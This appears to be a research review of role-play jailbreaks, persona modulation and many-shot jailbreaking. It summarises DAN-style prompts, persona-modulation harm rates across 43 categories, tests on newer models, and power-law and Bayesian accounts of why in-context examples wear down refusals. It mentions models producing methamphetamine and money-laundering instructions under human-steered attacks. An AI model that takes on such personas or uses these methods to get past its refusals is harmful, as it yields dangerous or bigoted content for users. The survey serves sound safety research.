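# Role-play jailbreaks and persona modulation: how easily language models take on a requested character's values

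## Personas, refusals and what it means to adopt a character's values

A role-play jailbreak is an attempt to get a language model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse, by telling it to play a character such as a fictional criminal or an AI without rules. A successful attempt is a security problem, and it also raises the question of how much of the character the model has adopted. The model may have only stopped refusing, or it may now be choosing as the character would. Developers and researchers also give models characters for good reasons, and a model that adopts a character easily may drop it just as easily.

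### How a text predictor comes to have a usual character

During pre-training, developers adjust a large language model's parameters so that it assigns high probability to each next word in an enormous body of human writing. To write, the model samples a word, adds it to the text and repeats. People wrote the training text and much of it is about people, so predicting it well requires some model of them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. What plausibly happens next depends on what David wants and on what Linda does not know. A persona is the character a model speaks and acts as in a given context, and a pre-trained model can produce a great many of them.

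Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write this down as a mixture of speakers:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here c is the conversation so far, u is the next utterance, and z is everything about the speaker that the text leaves unstated, such as mood, beliefs and goals. The right-hand side describes drawing a speaker who could plausibly be taking part in this conversation, then drawing something that speaker would write. When the conversation gives few clues about who is talking, many kinds of speaker remain plausible. A role-play instruction changes the second factor, p(z | c), by making one kind far more probable than the rest.

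A model fresh from pre-training is hard to use as an assistant because it will continue a question with more questions if that seems the likelier document. Developers first got around this by writing the input as a dialogue between a human and an assistant and having the model fill in the assistant's lines. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, an early Anthropic paper, set the goal of a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant and tested how far prompting alone would go. According to Marks and colleagues, the prompt contained fourteen sample conversations in which the assistant behaved helpfully. In post-training, the training that follows text prediction, developers change the model's parameters by rewarding the assistant's good replies and penalising harmful ones. The resulting model has a usual character, the default assistant persona, which appears without anyone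 asking for it.

Two recent results seem to disagree about how firmly post-training fixes that character. Kang and colleagues hold that post-training makes the speaker's personality largely independent of context. They compared seven open-weight base models (models before post-training) with their post-trained versions on the task of writing a human user's next turn. The base models assigned about the same probability to human-written turns as to their own output, while the post-trained models assigned far higher probability to their own output than to anything the humans had written. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), however, concludes that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its default persona. Both can be right, because Kang and colleagues told the post-trained models to continue as "the user" and named no particular character. A model can be bad at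 imitating an unspecified Reddit user and still drop its usual manner as soon as a prompt tells it to be a pirate.

### The role-play view

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) give an influential description of dialogue agents, which are language models set up for conversation. On their view, a dialogue agent role-plays a character, starting with the one described in a hidden opening prompt. They compare the model to an improviser rather than an actor with a script, because it hasn't committed to one part in advance. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person picks an object and then answers questions about it, but a model doesn't pick one. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well. They argue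 that characters work the same way, with many possible at once and each line of dialogue ruling some out. The conversation can therefore extend or overwrite the part the designers wrote. It also follows from their view, which they summarize as "role-play all the way down", that a jailbreak doesn't expose a true self underneath the character.

They had base models in mind and said it was unclear how post-training affects this picture. The debate has since turned to post-trained models. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, a forum post, recounts an exchange in which the philosopher David Chalmers objected that Claude, Anthropic's model, "realizes" the assistant rather than role-playing it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic asked in reply what the model is doing when it writes John F. Kennedy's lines in a transcript. Marks and colleagues leave open a range of positions, from a model that is a neutral simulation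 engine to one with alien aims of its own that wears the assistant as a mask.

Their observations do not settle the question. When they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats but left out the dialogue formatting, the model continued the request as if it were part of a data file, much as a base model would. But they also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete the *human's* line announcing a coin flip, where one outcome would give the assistant a task it prefers and the other a harmful task. The model wrote the outcome leading to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other 1% of the time. Across many variants, the base model typically split about evenly. Some of the default persona's preferences seem to influence what the model writes for another speaker.

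Researchers can study how a model behaves without settling whether it really has values. Chalmers (2026), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the terms "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". "Values" can be used in a similarly qualified sense, to mean a pattern in what a model chooses, whatever lies behind it.

### System prompts, refusals and jailbreaks

Most chat products start each conversation with a system prompt, which is a set of instructions, usually from the developer or operator, that comes before the user's first message. A system prompt may set the tone, limit the topics or assign a persona, such as a patient maths tutor. It is part of the model's context and doesn't change the model's parameters. An operator can rewrite a system prompt in a minute, whereas the effects of post-training persist across all conversations.

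Marks and colleagues treat refusing, or declining a request, chiefly as a trait of the assistant character, which prefers not to help with harm. However, something like refusal also occurs without that character, at least for extreme content. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document on making a biological weapon, with no assistant in it, the model changed the subject every time. Replacing the assistant with another character may therefore not remove all refusals.

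A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks do not involve a character, such as the near-gibberish strings, found by automated search, that Marks and colleagues regard as exploiting something like a software bug. Persona modulation instructs the model to behave as a specific character who is likely to comply with harmful requests. Many-shot conditioning uses example exchanges in the context, rather than an instruction, to set a pattern that the model continues. Both methods aim to make the model permissive, meaning willing to answer requests that the default assistant persona would refuse. Anthropic, summarising work by Lu and colleagues, reports that only some characters far from the default comply with harmful requests at substantial rates.

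### Refusals, voice and choices

Saying that a model "adopted the character's values" can mean that it dropped its refusals, spoke in the character's voice, or chose as the character would in situations the prompt didn't cover. To distinguish these meanings, suppose someone tells a model to be Vera, a ruthless negotiator, and to buy a used sailing boat from its elderly owner. Assume that the default assistant persona would decline to invent a rival offer, because that means lying to the seller.

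The model might drop its refusal to write the fake offer but adopt nothing else from Vera. It would write the offer on request, in its usual courteous prose, and then recommend paying the full asking price because the boat is worth it. Or it might adopt only Vera's clipped, scornful voice, while declining to invent the offer and agreeing to the asking price as soon as the owner mentions that his late wife chose the sails. In a third version, the model stays polite and honest throughout, but when the owner lets slip that his mooring lease runs out on Friday, it suggests they talk again on Thursday evening, even though nobody has told it to exploit deadlines.

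Only the third version is value adoption, which means making the choices a character's values call for across situations, beyond sounding like the character. This overlaps with dropping refusals, because a thoroughly ruthless Vera would also tell the lie, and a model that never lies can adopt her values only in part. But most choices, ruthless or kind, involve nothing a model would refuse, so a count of dropped refusals doesn't measure them.

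Voice is comparatively easy to grade. Lu and colleagues had a judge model sort replies by whether the model fully assumed a role, showed some attributes of the role while still identifying as an AI, or did not take it on. With roles close to the default, such as lawyer, models typically offered legal help but still called themselves language models. These labels capture manner and claimed identity, but they cannot show whether a model playing a lawyer would turn away a client over a conflict of interest.

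Shanahan and colleagues describe a case in which a model has to do more than sound dishonest. It plays a dishonest car dealer with two potential buyers, one who knows the car's mileage but not its age, and one who knows its age but not its mileage. To play the part, the model has to deceive the first buyer about the age and the second about the mileage, without lying to either about what they already know. This requires it to track what each buyer knows and use that for the dealer's ends.

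Testing whether a persona changes a model's choices is difficult because a short description fits many different people, as Kang and colleagues note in another context. "Ruthless negotiator" doesn't settle whether the character tips waiters, so two runs of the same prompt can differ on that without either being wrong. A fair test therefore needs values definite enough to imply particular choices. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) prompted models with a single dominant value from psychological theory, then compared their behaviour, including charity and everyday conduct, with the links between values and behaviour that psychologists have found in people. It reports significant agreement, which is some evidence that a prompt can change more than a model's voice.

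### Putting a persona on and displacing it

How easily a model adopts a persona is a separate question from how easily an installed persona can be displaced, meaning replaced by another persona or by the default one. To study adoption, a researcher starts with the default assistant persona and asks the model to play Vera. To study displacement, the researcher starts with Vera already installed through a system prompt or training, then tries to displace her.

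A role-play jailbreak installs one persona and displaces another, since the default assistant is itself an installed persona. Developers put more work into that persona than into any other, and it still sometimes gives way, which suggests that personas resting on a paragraph of instructions are also easy to displace. There is also a general argument that a persona that is easy to adopt is easy to remove. If a persona exists in the context, as the role-play view holds, later text can overwrite it by the same mechanism that created it. But a persona trained into the model's parameters differs from text in the context, and the coin-flip result suggests that trained preferences can persist even while the model is speaking as another character. Neither argument settles the question without experiments.

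Displacement matters most to people who hope to get safety from imitation. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) propose using a powerful predictor to produce what human researchers would write, for example on AI safety itself. They consider it highly unsafe to have the model predict another AI, whose aims might be bad. Cohen and Hutter argue more broadly, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, that a system that took control of humanity and let it die out would be an obviously poor imitation of any human, because no human has ever gained total control and very few would accept extinction if they did. A more modest forum proposal, *project miri as a service*, is to fine-tune the best available model on everything that alignment researchers have written, starting with those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and consult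 the result as a partial replica of them.

These plans rely on a trusted person's judgement, so they work only while the model keeps choosing as that person would. Hubinger and colleagues say that trusting a model's step-by-step reasoning requires believing that the model is predicting trustworthy reasoners, and knowing what sort of reasoner it is predicting at each step. They also show how little a prompt guarantees. Under the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", GPT-3.5 wrote that no single solution exists. When they relabelled the document as a technical report from ARC, the Alignment Research Center, GPT-3.5 produced text announcing a full solution. The new text sounded like the work of a competent researcher, but they could not tell whether it was the model's best attempt.

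Pressure makes this worse. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a forum essay in favour of imitating one particular person, concedes that torture could probably turn a digital copy of almost anyone against the original, and that a copy would tend to drift from the original over time. The essay's author thinks the torture cases can be kept very rare. With a language model, though, anyone who can type into the conversation can apply pressure with almost no effort, as often as they like. A commenter on the MIRI proposal suggests putting questions to both the replica and the researcher and seeing how far the answers differ. That would be a sensible check on ordinary judgement, but a replica could pass it by agreeing with the researcher on every calm question and still give way at the tenth insistent request. People give way too, so it is fair to expect a replica to be only as steady as the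 person it copies.

Experiments measure different parts of what it means to adopt a character's values. Persona-modulation and many-shot experiments measure permissiveness by the harmful-response rate, the share of responses that a judge labels harmful. Varying one part of a role-play prompt at a time can show whether the character or another feature of the prompt undoes the refusal. Activations, the internal numerical states a model computes while reading and writing text, indicate how far the model has moved from its default persona. Value questionnaires and simulated decisions come closer to measuring choices, though a questionnaire answer can still be voice. To measure displacement, researchers install a persona by prompt or by training and record how much of it survives an attempt to replace it.

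## Experiments that tell a model to be someone else

### "Do Anything Now"

Users tried role-play on ChatGPT before researchers measured it. OpenAI released the chatbot at the end of November 2022, and by early January people were sharing a prompt that told it to be DAN, short for "do anything now", a character free of the usual rules for AI systems. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. Going by the platforms' labels, 1,405 of them were jailbreaks. Most of this was amateur work, since 632 of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak did so only once.

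DAN and its close variants form the oldest and most widespread family in the collection. These prompts turned ChatGPT into another character and repeated that this character had no rules to follow. Later families added other devices, such as false claims of special access or a fictional setting for the request. Many of the jailbreaks also resemble harmless prompts for role-playing games, which makes them hard to filter by meaning.

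Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each of the eleven largest families on 390 questions about topics that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak, 68.5% on average with one, and 99.8% with the most effective one. The 41% baseline is high because the prohibited topics included political lobbying and legal and financial advice, which the model often helped with by default. The 68.5% average therefore includes many answers that the default assistant persona would have given anyway.

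On some topics, the jailbreaks made the model less willing to help. ChatGPT would write political campaign emails when asked directly, but under one of the prompts it declined, saying that its character existed to satisfy men's desires, not to write emails. Shen and colleagues attribute this to a badly designed prompt. The refusal is also weak evidence that a persona can change what a model turns down as well as what it allows.

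After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the tested prompts succeeded less than a tenth of the time. But when Shen and colleagues changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. OpenAI seems to have blocked particular texts without making the model much less willing to play the characters in them. The DAN prompts are also a poor test of role-play, because they mix the character with other kinds of pressure, including repeated orders and penalties for refusing.

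### Persona modulation across 43 kinds of harm

In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) used characters suited to each request instead of an all-purpose rule-breaker. They listed 43 categories of content that model providers prohibited, from promoting sexism to spreading malware. For each category, they had GPT-4 produce one question, five personas likely to answer it harmfully, and three prompts for each persona. They sampled three answers per prompt, for a total of 45 answers per category and 1,935 per model. As a baseline, they asked each model every question 20 times with no persona.

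The targets were GPT-4 itself, Anthropic's Claude 2 and the open-weight model Vicuna-33B. The persona went in the system prompt for GPT-4 and Vicuna, and in the user's message for Claude 2, which had no system prompt at the time.

| Model | Harmful-response rate with a persona | Harmful-response rate without a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 61.03% | 1.40% |
| GPT-4 | 42.48% | 0.23% |
| Vicuna-33B | 35.92% | 0.23% |

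One sentence in the paper swaps the Claude and Vicuna figures, but its abstract and its tables agree on the values given here.

A separate instance of GPT-4, shown only the answer, classified whether it contained harmful content related to the category. Shah and colleagues compared these classifications with their own labels for 300 answers. They agreed with 91% of its harmful labels, but it flagged only 66% of the answers they considered harmful, so they treat their rates as lower bounds. If the same error rates held for all of GPT-4's answers, its true rate of harmful answers with a persona would be closer to 59% than to the measured 42%.

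The paper's headline result is that persona modulation made GPT-4's harmful answers 185 times as common. But only two of the 860 baseline answers (0.23%) were harmful, and a third harmful answer would have cut the multiple to about 122, so the absolute rates are more informative.

### What the baseline counts

Nearly all the questions that the paper prints can be answered harmlessly, so the low baselines aren't good evidence that the models refused and that the persona prompts then overcame most of those refusals. For the disinformation category, the question was how someone might spread their perspective widely. Any assistant will answer that, probably with advice about blogs and public speaking, and the judge will rightly call the answer harmless. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and its safeguards kept it from producing very explicit ones. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that some miss their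 target: for the genocide category, GPT-4 wrote a question about population control.

In most of these cases the default assistant had nothing to refuse, and the harmful intent came from the assigned persona. Telling a model to be an aggressive propagandist and then asking how to spread a perspective amounts to asking for advice on propaganda. The rates of 0.23% without the persona and 42.48% with it therefore describe answers to two different requests. To measure dropped refusals, an experimenter would state the harmful request plainly and count how often the model refuses it with and without the persona.

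According to Shah and colleagues, leading models generally declined to take on characters like these, and attacks needed carefully written prompts to get round that refusal. They estimate that a person working alone needed one to four hours for a successful attack. GPT-4 could write the prompts in seconds, though less reliably, while GPT-3.5 mostly failed. The results show that suitable prompts existed and that a capable model could find them quickly. But the paper doesn't report how often a plain request to take on a character failed, so it is hard to say how easily GPT-4 took on a harmful persona.

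They also show that a model in character will answer an open question with the character's opinions. Asked about the roles of men and women in society, for example, a model answered that men are natural leaders and that women belong at home, though the question hadn't invited that view. This is slightly more than dropping a refusal, because the model had to work out what such a person would say. But it had little to work out, since the personas were chosen for the attitude the judge was looking for. Similarly, if a model playing Vera, the ruthless negotiator, gave a speech praising ruthlessness, we would learn less about whether it had adopted her values than we would from seeing what it did when it learned that the boat's owner was about to lose his mooring.

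### Opinions and deeds

Shah and colleagues report that their attack was particularly effective for xenophobia, disinformation and sexism. Supporting child labour, violating copyright and promoting cult behaviour also scored above 84%. The table gives the average across the three models for some of the highest and lowest categories and one from the middle, along with the subject of the question used to represent each category.

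| Category | Harmful-response rate with a persona | Subject of the question |
|---|---|---|
| Promoting xenophobia | 96.30% | Views on different cultures |
| Supporting child labour | 85.93% | Children contributing to the workforce |
| Promoting disinformation campaigns | 82.96% | Spreading one's perspective widely |
| Promoting sexism | 80.74% | The roles of men and women |
| Encouraging tax evasion | 67.41% | Keeping more of one's income |
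| Promoting doxing (publishing private details) | 11.11% | The importance of personal information |
| Encouraging theft | 2.96% | The redistribution of wealth |
| Supporting revenge porn | 2.22% | Relationships and privacy |
| Disseminating sexually explicit content | 2.22% | An intense moment between two people |
| Promoting cannibalism | 0.00% | Unconventional dietary habits |

In most of the top categories, the harm lies in stating an opinion. Several crimes rank near the bottom, including theft, doxing and spreading malware (10.37%). This ranking might seem to show that the models took on a character's opinions but stopped short of helping with the character's crimes. If so, the experiment would mostly be evidence about how models speak in character.

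The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because each category had only one question, so all 45 answers depend on the wording of one sentence. A xenophobe asked about different cultures can hardly reply in character without saying something xenophobic. But a thief asked about the redistribution of wealth can answer at length without encouraging theft, and a cannibal asked about unusual diets may talk about insects. The low rates could reflect questions that didn't lead to the harmful subject, in which case they don't show what the models would have refused.

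Some practical categories also had high rates: insider trading (71.11%), tax evasion (67.41%) and human trafficking (63.70%). The printed answer on tax evasion lists generalities, such as hiding income offshore, with a remark that they may not be legal or ethical. The rates measure how often answers contained harmful content, not whether anyone could use it. Shah and colleagues note that a better measure would consider how easily someone could find the same information with a search engine. So a high rate in a practical category doesn't establish that the models gave serious help.

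A further set of trials suggests that these attacks could get practical help from the model. A person corrected GPT-4's drafts and continued the conversation after the first answer, which took 10 to 30 minutes per attack. Shah and colleagues say this produced harmful answers to almost every question, even in categories where the automatic version had done badly. GPT-4 gave instructions for making methamphetamine and laundering money, for example. These cases are better evidence that the model stopped refusing than anything in the main experiment. However, they are selected examples with no success rate, and because a determined person was steering the conversation, the results can't be attributed to the persona alone.

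The wording of the questions also can't explain the large differences between the three models. In the terrorism category, all three received the same personas and the same question about the effects of extreme beliefs, but Claude 2 gave a harmful answer 73.33% of the time, while GPT-4 and Vicuna each did so 8.89% of the time. On bullying, the rates were 75.56% for Claude 2, 2.22% for GPT-4 and zero for Vicuna. However, GPT-4 scored highest on ableism and Vicuna on insider trading. Placing the persona in the user's message may have affected Claude 2's results, but it wouldn't account for the differences between GPT-4 and Vicuna, which scored 100% and 33.33% respectively on ableism. How readily a model took on a character seems to have depended on the combination of model and character, which an overall average doesn't show.

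### The same attack on newer models

More than two years later, Lu and colleagues sampled 1,100 pairs of persona prompt and question, covering 44 categories, from a dataset by Shah and colleagues. They gave the pairs to three open-weight models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Between 65.3% and 88.5% of the responses were harmful, depending on the model. When the models received only the question, 0.5% to 4.5% of the responses were harmful.

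This version partly repairs the baseline. Several of the questions that Lu and colleagues print give an assistant something to object to. One asks for strategies to make a ransomware attack succeed, and another asks how to design institutions around the supposed limitations of women. Others still look innocent, such as how alternative news sources can win more followers. The low baseline must therefore include refusals, harmless answers to loaded questions and harmless answers to harmless questions, in unknown proportions. Harmless answers were probably common, since the models usually still engaged with the question and gave a harmless reply when Lu and colleagues pushed their activations towards the default persona.

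The new rates are higher than those from 2023, but the questions and the judge also changed, so the increase doesn't show that models have become easier to manipulate. The new judge, DeepSeek-V3, agreed with a human rater on 91.6% of 200 responses, while the 2023 judge missed a third of the harmful answers. Roughly correcting all three 2023 rates for that judge's errors, as was done for GPT-4 above, gives a range of about 50% to 84%, which largely overlaps with the new range. The safer conclusion is that a published attack still worked on widely used open-weight models long after its authors had warned developers about it.

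### Current frontier models

The strongest models of 2026 are much harder to jailbreak, but there is little data on role-play in particular. The most relevant figures come from *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study of three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and the later Fable 5.1. Franco used 7,826 harmful requests and several kinds of automated attack, and counted an attempt as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the response harmful.

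One kind of attack put requests into six fixed templates, one of which was role-play in the style of DAN. Together, the templates succeeded in 0.17% of attempts against Opus 4.8 (80 confirmed jailbreaks) and 0.04% against Fable 5 (17 confirmed jailbreaks). Franco doesn't give a separate rate for the role-play template, but even if it produced all of those jailbreaks, it would have worked on about 1% of the requests to Opus 4.8 and 0.2% of those to Fable 5. The old, fixed form of the DAN approach has therefore almost stopped working against these two models. An initial automatic scorer may have missed some successes, but it would have to have missed a great many to change that conclusion. Franco did not try the templates on Fable 5.1.

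Another attack rewrote each request once using human persuasion techniques, including role-play, appeals to authority and hypothetical scenarios. It succeeded in 3.00% of attempts against Opus 4.8, 0.42% against Fable 5 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1. The newest model did worst, but Franco used a newer attacking model against it, which may explain part of the gap. Again, there is no separate figure for role-play.

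Franco finds that Fable 5.1 tends to give way to plausible professional settings, such as a researcher who studies coercion or a compliance team that models fraud. Those settings assign a character to the user, and the model can comply without changing its own because a helpful assistant would assist a real researcher. The 7.63% therefore doesn't measure how often Fable 5.1 takes on harmful characters. Persona modulation changes the model's own character, so it calls for a different defence.

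Franco also read a sample of the confirmed jailbreaks of Fable 5.1 in full. Roughly a fifth opened with a refusal or a cautionary note and then supplied what was requested, in one case by listing manipulation tactics as things to recognise. These answers still sounded like the default persona, so a grader who looked only at manner would have scored them as resisting the jailbreak.

Other evaluations from 2026 report overall resistance to jailbreaks:

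- OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also describes the newer model as more robust over longer interactions.
- Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds. It is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.
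- *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports on a search for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as prompts that succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. The search turned up many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

None of these figures separates role-play from other methods. They also concern weapons and cyberattacks, while the highest rates in 2023 were mostly for bigoted or otherwise objectionable opinions. A model could refuse every request about nerve agents and still play a convincing xenophobe. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) tests whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques, but for now it deliberately leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgement. This is reasonable, since a novelist may have good reason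 to ask for a bigot's lines, but it means the index can't show whether models still take on such opinions as readily as GPT-4 did.

It is also hard to judge from these numbers how firmly a model holds its default persona, because companies now add other safeguards around their models. OpenAI combines the model's own refusals with separate classifiers that look for misuse, and such a classifier could stop an answer the model had already begun to write in character. In Franco's tests, Fable 5 returned nothing to about 44% of the persuasion and search attacks, and each empty response counted as a success for the defence. The open-weight models that Lu and colleagues ran had no such outer layer, so their rates of 65.3% to 88.5% reflect the models alone. OpenAI does attribute Astra's higher refusal rate on cyberattacks to new training of the model itself, which suggests that developers can strengthen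 a model's own refusals. But a refusal rate for cyberattacks can't show whether that training also makes the model less willing to take on another persona.

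## Many-shot conditioning: examples in place of instructions

A prompt can give a model a persona without naming or describing one. Instead of telling a model to be Vera, the ruthless negotiator, someone could show it fifty exchanges in which the assistant invents rival offers and exploits sellers' deadlines, and then ask it to write to the boat's owner. The most likely next reply is one the same speaker would write. In the mixture-of-speakers formula of Kang and colleagues, examples change p(z | c), the probability of each kind of speaker, just as an instruction does, but the model has to infer the speaker from its earlier replies.

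Researchers call these examples shots. In many-shot conditioning, whoever writes the prompt also makes up the assistant's earlier lines, unlike drift in ordinary long conversations, where the model wrote those lines itself.

### From five examples to 256

Anil, Durmus and colleagues studied the method in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), after developers had extended context windows from the length of a long essay to that of several novels. A context window is the amount of text a model can read at once. They prompted Anthropic's Claude 2.0 with up to a few hundred invented exchanges in which an assistant complied with harmful requests, followed by a new harmful request. They report that five examples had no effect and 256 worked consistently. The table gives the harmful-response rate for four kinds of request.

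| Number of examples | Violent or hateful content | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

"Consistently" is too strong a word for these requests, since the model still didn't answer most of the violent and hateful ones after 205 examples. It better describes another test, in which the examples showed an assistant insulting people who had asked innocent questions. With about eight examples, the model gave insults more than half the time, and with 256 it did so more than 90% of the time.

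The experiment avoids the main weakness of the persona-modulation studies, whose questions often had harmless answers. Anil and colleagues reviewed a sample of their requests by hand to check that a direct answer would be harmful, and with one example the model complied less than 1% of the time. The rates in the table therefore measure how often the model answered requests it would normally refuse. Anil and colleagues also tested the method on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, where prompts with 128 examples succeeded 31% of the time against Claude 2.0. The best competing method had succeeded 2% of the time, and a collection of jailbreaks written by people had never worked.

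When all the examples concerned discrimination, Claude 2.0 still refused requests for help with deception. When they covered every category except deception, it complied about as often as it did after examples of deception. This would be expected if the model were inferring what kind of person was speaking. Someone who makes bigoted remarks isn't necessarily dishonest, but someone who answers every other kind of forbidden question would probably help with deception too. On most other topics, leaving out the matching examples reduced the success rate, though the rate still rose with the number of examples.

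### A questionnaire for psychopathy

Anil and colleagues also used examples to change what models said about themselves. They filled the context with yes-or-no questions that test for psychopathy, such as whether the model agrees with a callous statement, each answered as a psychopath would. After more than about 128 examples, Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B all gave psychopathic answers to new questions nearly 100% of the time. Claude 2.0 did the same on tests for narcissism, Machiavellianism, a desire to acquire resources and the view that ends justify means.

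A count of dropped refusals would miss what these answers show, because they involve no harmful help. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, used questionnaires from the same collection and note that "yes" matches the trait for only half of the statements. To answer a new question correctly, a model therefore has to work out which answer the trait calls for, so the models weren't just repeating a word.

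However, a model could earn the same score without representing a psychopath, simply by reversing its usual answers, because the default assistant persona gives the opposite answer to nearly all of these questions. Models can learn such reversals. When Bigelow and colleagues gave a model financial news sentences with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" switched around, it learned the new labelling along a similar curve, though no character was involved. Answers to any questionnaire may also differ from behaviour, so a model that agrees that other people are there to be used might still treat the boat's owner fairly.

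### The power law

The effect of adding examples followed a regular pattern, which Anil and colleagues describe with this formula:

−E[log P(harmful response | n examples)] = C·n^(−α) + K

P is the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful response after n examples, and E is the average over many requests. The left-hand side measures how unlikely the harmful responses are, and it falls as examples accumulate. C sets the height of the curve, which is greater for a model that starts out less likely to give harmful responses. The exponent α sets how quickly the curve falls, and K is the level it approaches as n grows. If K is zero, plotting the left-hand side against n on logarithmic scales gives a straight line with slope −α, and with an exponent of 0.5, it takes four times as many examples to halve the left-hand side.

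The formula describes log-probabilities, not success rates. Even a model that never refuses would give a low probability to any one wording of a long answer, so its K can be well above zero. Unlike success rates, log-probabilities show progress towards a jailbreak before any attempt succeeds.

Anil and colleagues also tested the base model behind Claude 2.0 on six harmless tasks, including trivia, logic and common-sense questions, and found that its predictions of the right answers improved with the number of examples according to the same kind of power law. They infer that many-shot jailbreaking probably uses the same mechanism as in-context learning, which is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. If so, developers can't simply remove the mechanism, because users depend on in-context learning. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also tended to learn faster from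 both harmful and harmless examples.

Many processes produce power laws, so a shared curve is only suggestive evidence of a shared mechanism. Anil and colleagues describe a possible one in which part of the network averages a signal over all the examples and passes the result on. As n grows, random differences between the examples cancel out, and the expected success rate approaches its limit with an error proportional to 1/n. Averaging alone therefore produces a power law with an exponent of 1, without any inference about a speaker. They didn't test whether real models work this way.

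The law helps show what post-training achieves. Anil and colleagues tracked the curve during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good replies, and during reinforcement learning, in which it receives rewards for them. Both raised C and left α about the same, as did training on harmless replies to many-shot attacks of up to ten examples. If K is zero and an attack succeeds once the left-hand side falls to L, the attack needs (C/L)^(1/α) examples. When α is 0.5, doubling C therefore quadruples that number. This helps protect a model with a short context window, but a long enough prompt would still succeed.

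### Inferring the speaker by Bayes' rule

A simple model explains why examples might work and why training would only delay them. Suppose that the speaker is either the default assistant persona or a permissive one. Before any examples, the permissive persona has some small prior odds. Each example then multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio r, which is how many times more probable the exchange would be if the speaker were permissive. Taking logarithms turns this into a sum:

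log odds after n examples = log prior odds + n·log r

If the prior odds of the permissive persona are 1 to 10,000 and r is 2, the odds pass even at the 14th example, because 2^13 is 8,192 and 2^14 is 16,384. The persona's probability rises abruptly, from about 9% after 10 examples to 99% after 20. If training makes the prior odds ten times lower, the attacker needs 17 examples instead of 14, and each further tenfold reduction adds only three or four. Lowering r helps the defender more. If r is 1.1, the attacker needs 97 examples to pass even odds from the original prior.

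Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this result in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one. If the bad component has any weight, and its sentences remain distinguishable from those of the good one, then some prompt will make the whole model behave almost as badly as the bad component. Under a further assumption, a long enough adversarial prompt can overcome a protective prompt placed before it. In principle, then, training that makes bad behaviour rare without eliminating it can't rule out these attacks. But the required prompt could be longer than any real context window, and the proof applies only to models that can be divided up in this way.

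The toy calculation also doesn't match the data. When the permissive persona is already well ahead, −log P is roughly the remaining odds of the default, which shrink by a factor of r with every example, so −log P decays exponentially. If r = 2, each further example halves it. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.5 and no floor, halving it after 20 examples would take 60 more.

The toy likelihood ratios are also suspiciously low. If the default persona complied with one harmful request in a hundred and the permissive persona always complied, a single act of compliance would have a likelihood ratio of 100, and two examples would turn prior odds of 1 to 10,000 into even odds. Claude 2.0 needed dozens of examples, so either its prior odds on the permissive persona were extremely low or it gave each invented exchange far less weight than this calculation implies.

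### Tests of the Bayesian account

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, built a more flexible version of the Bayesian model, in which a fitted coefficient sets how much a language model learns from each example. On seven post-trained language models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, it fitted about as well as power laws did, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. It had a clearer advantage on small models trained on artificial data, where it was the best at predicting the rest of a curve from the first 5%. Arora and colleagues say that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but don't prove it, because laws with no Bayesian basis fit equally well.

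Their parameters can be interpreted directly, however. The researchers compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that post-training had lowered the prior probability of unsafe behaviour, but that enough examples still produced it. This agrees with Anil and colleagues' finding that training Claude raised the starting point of the curve without changing its exponent.

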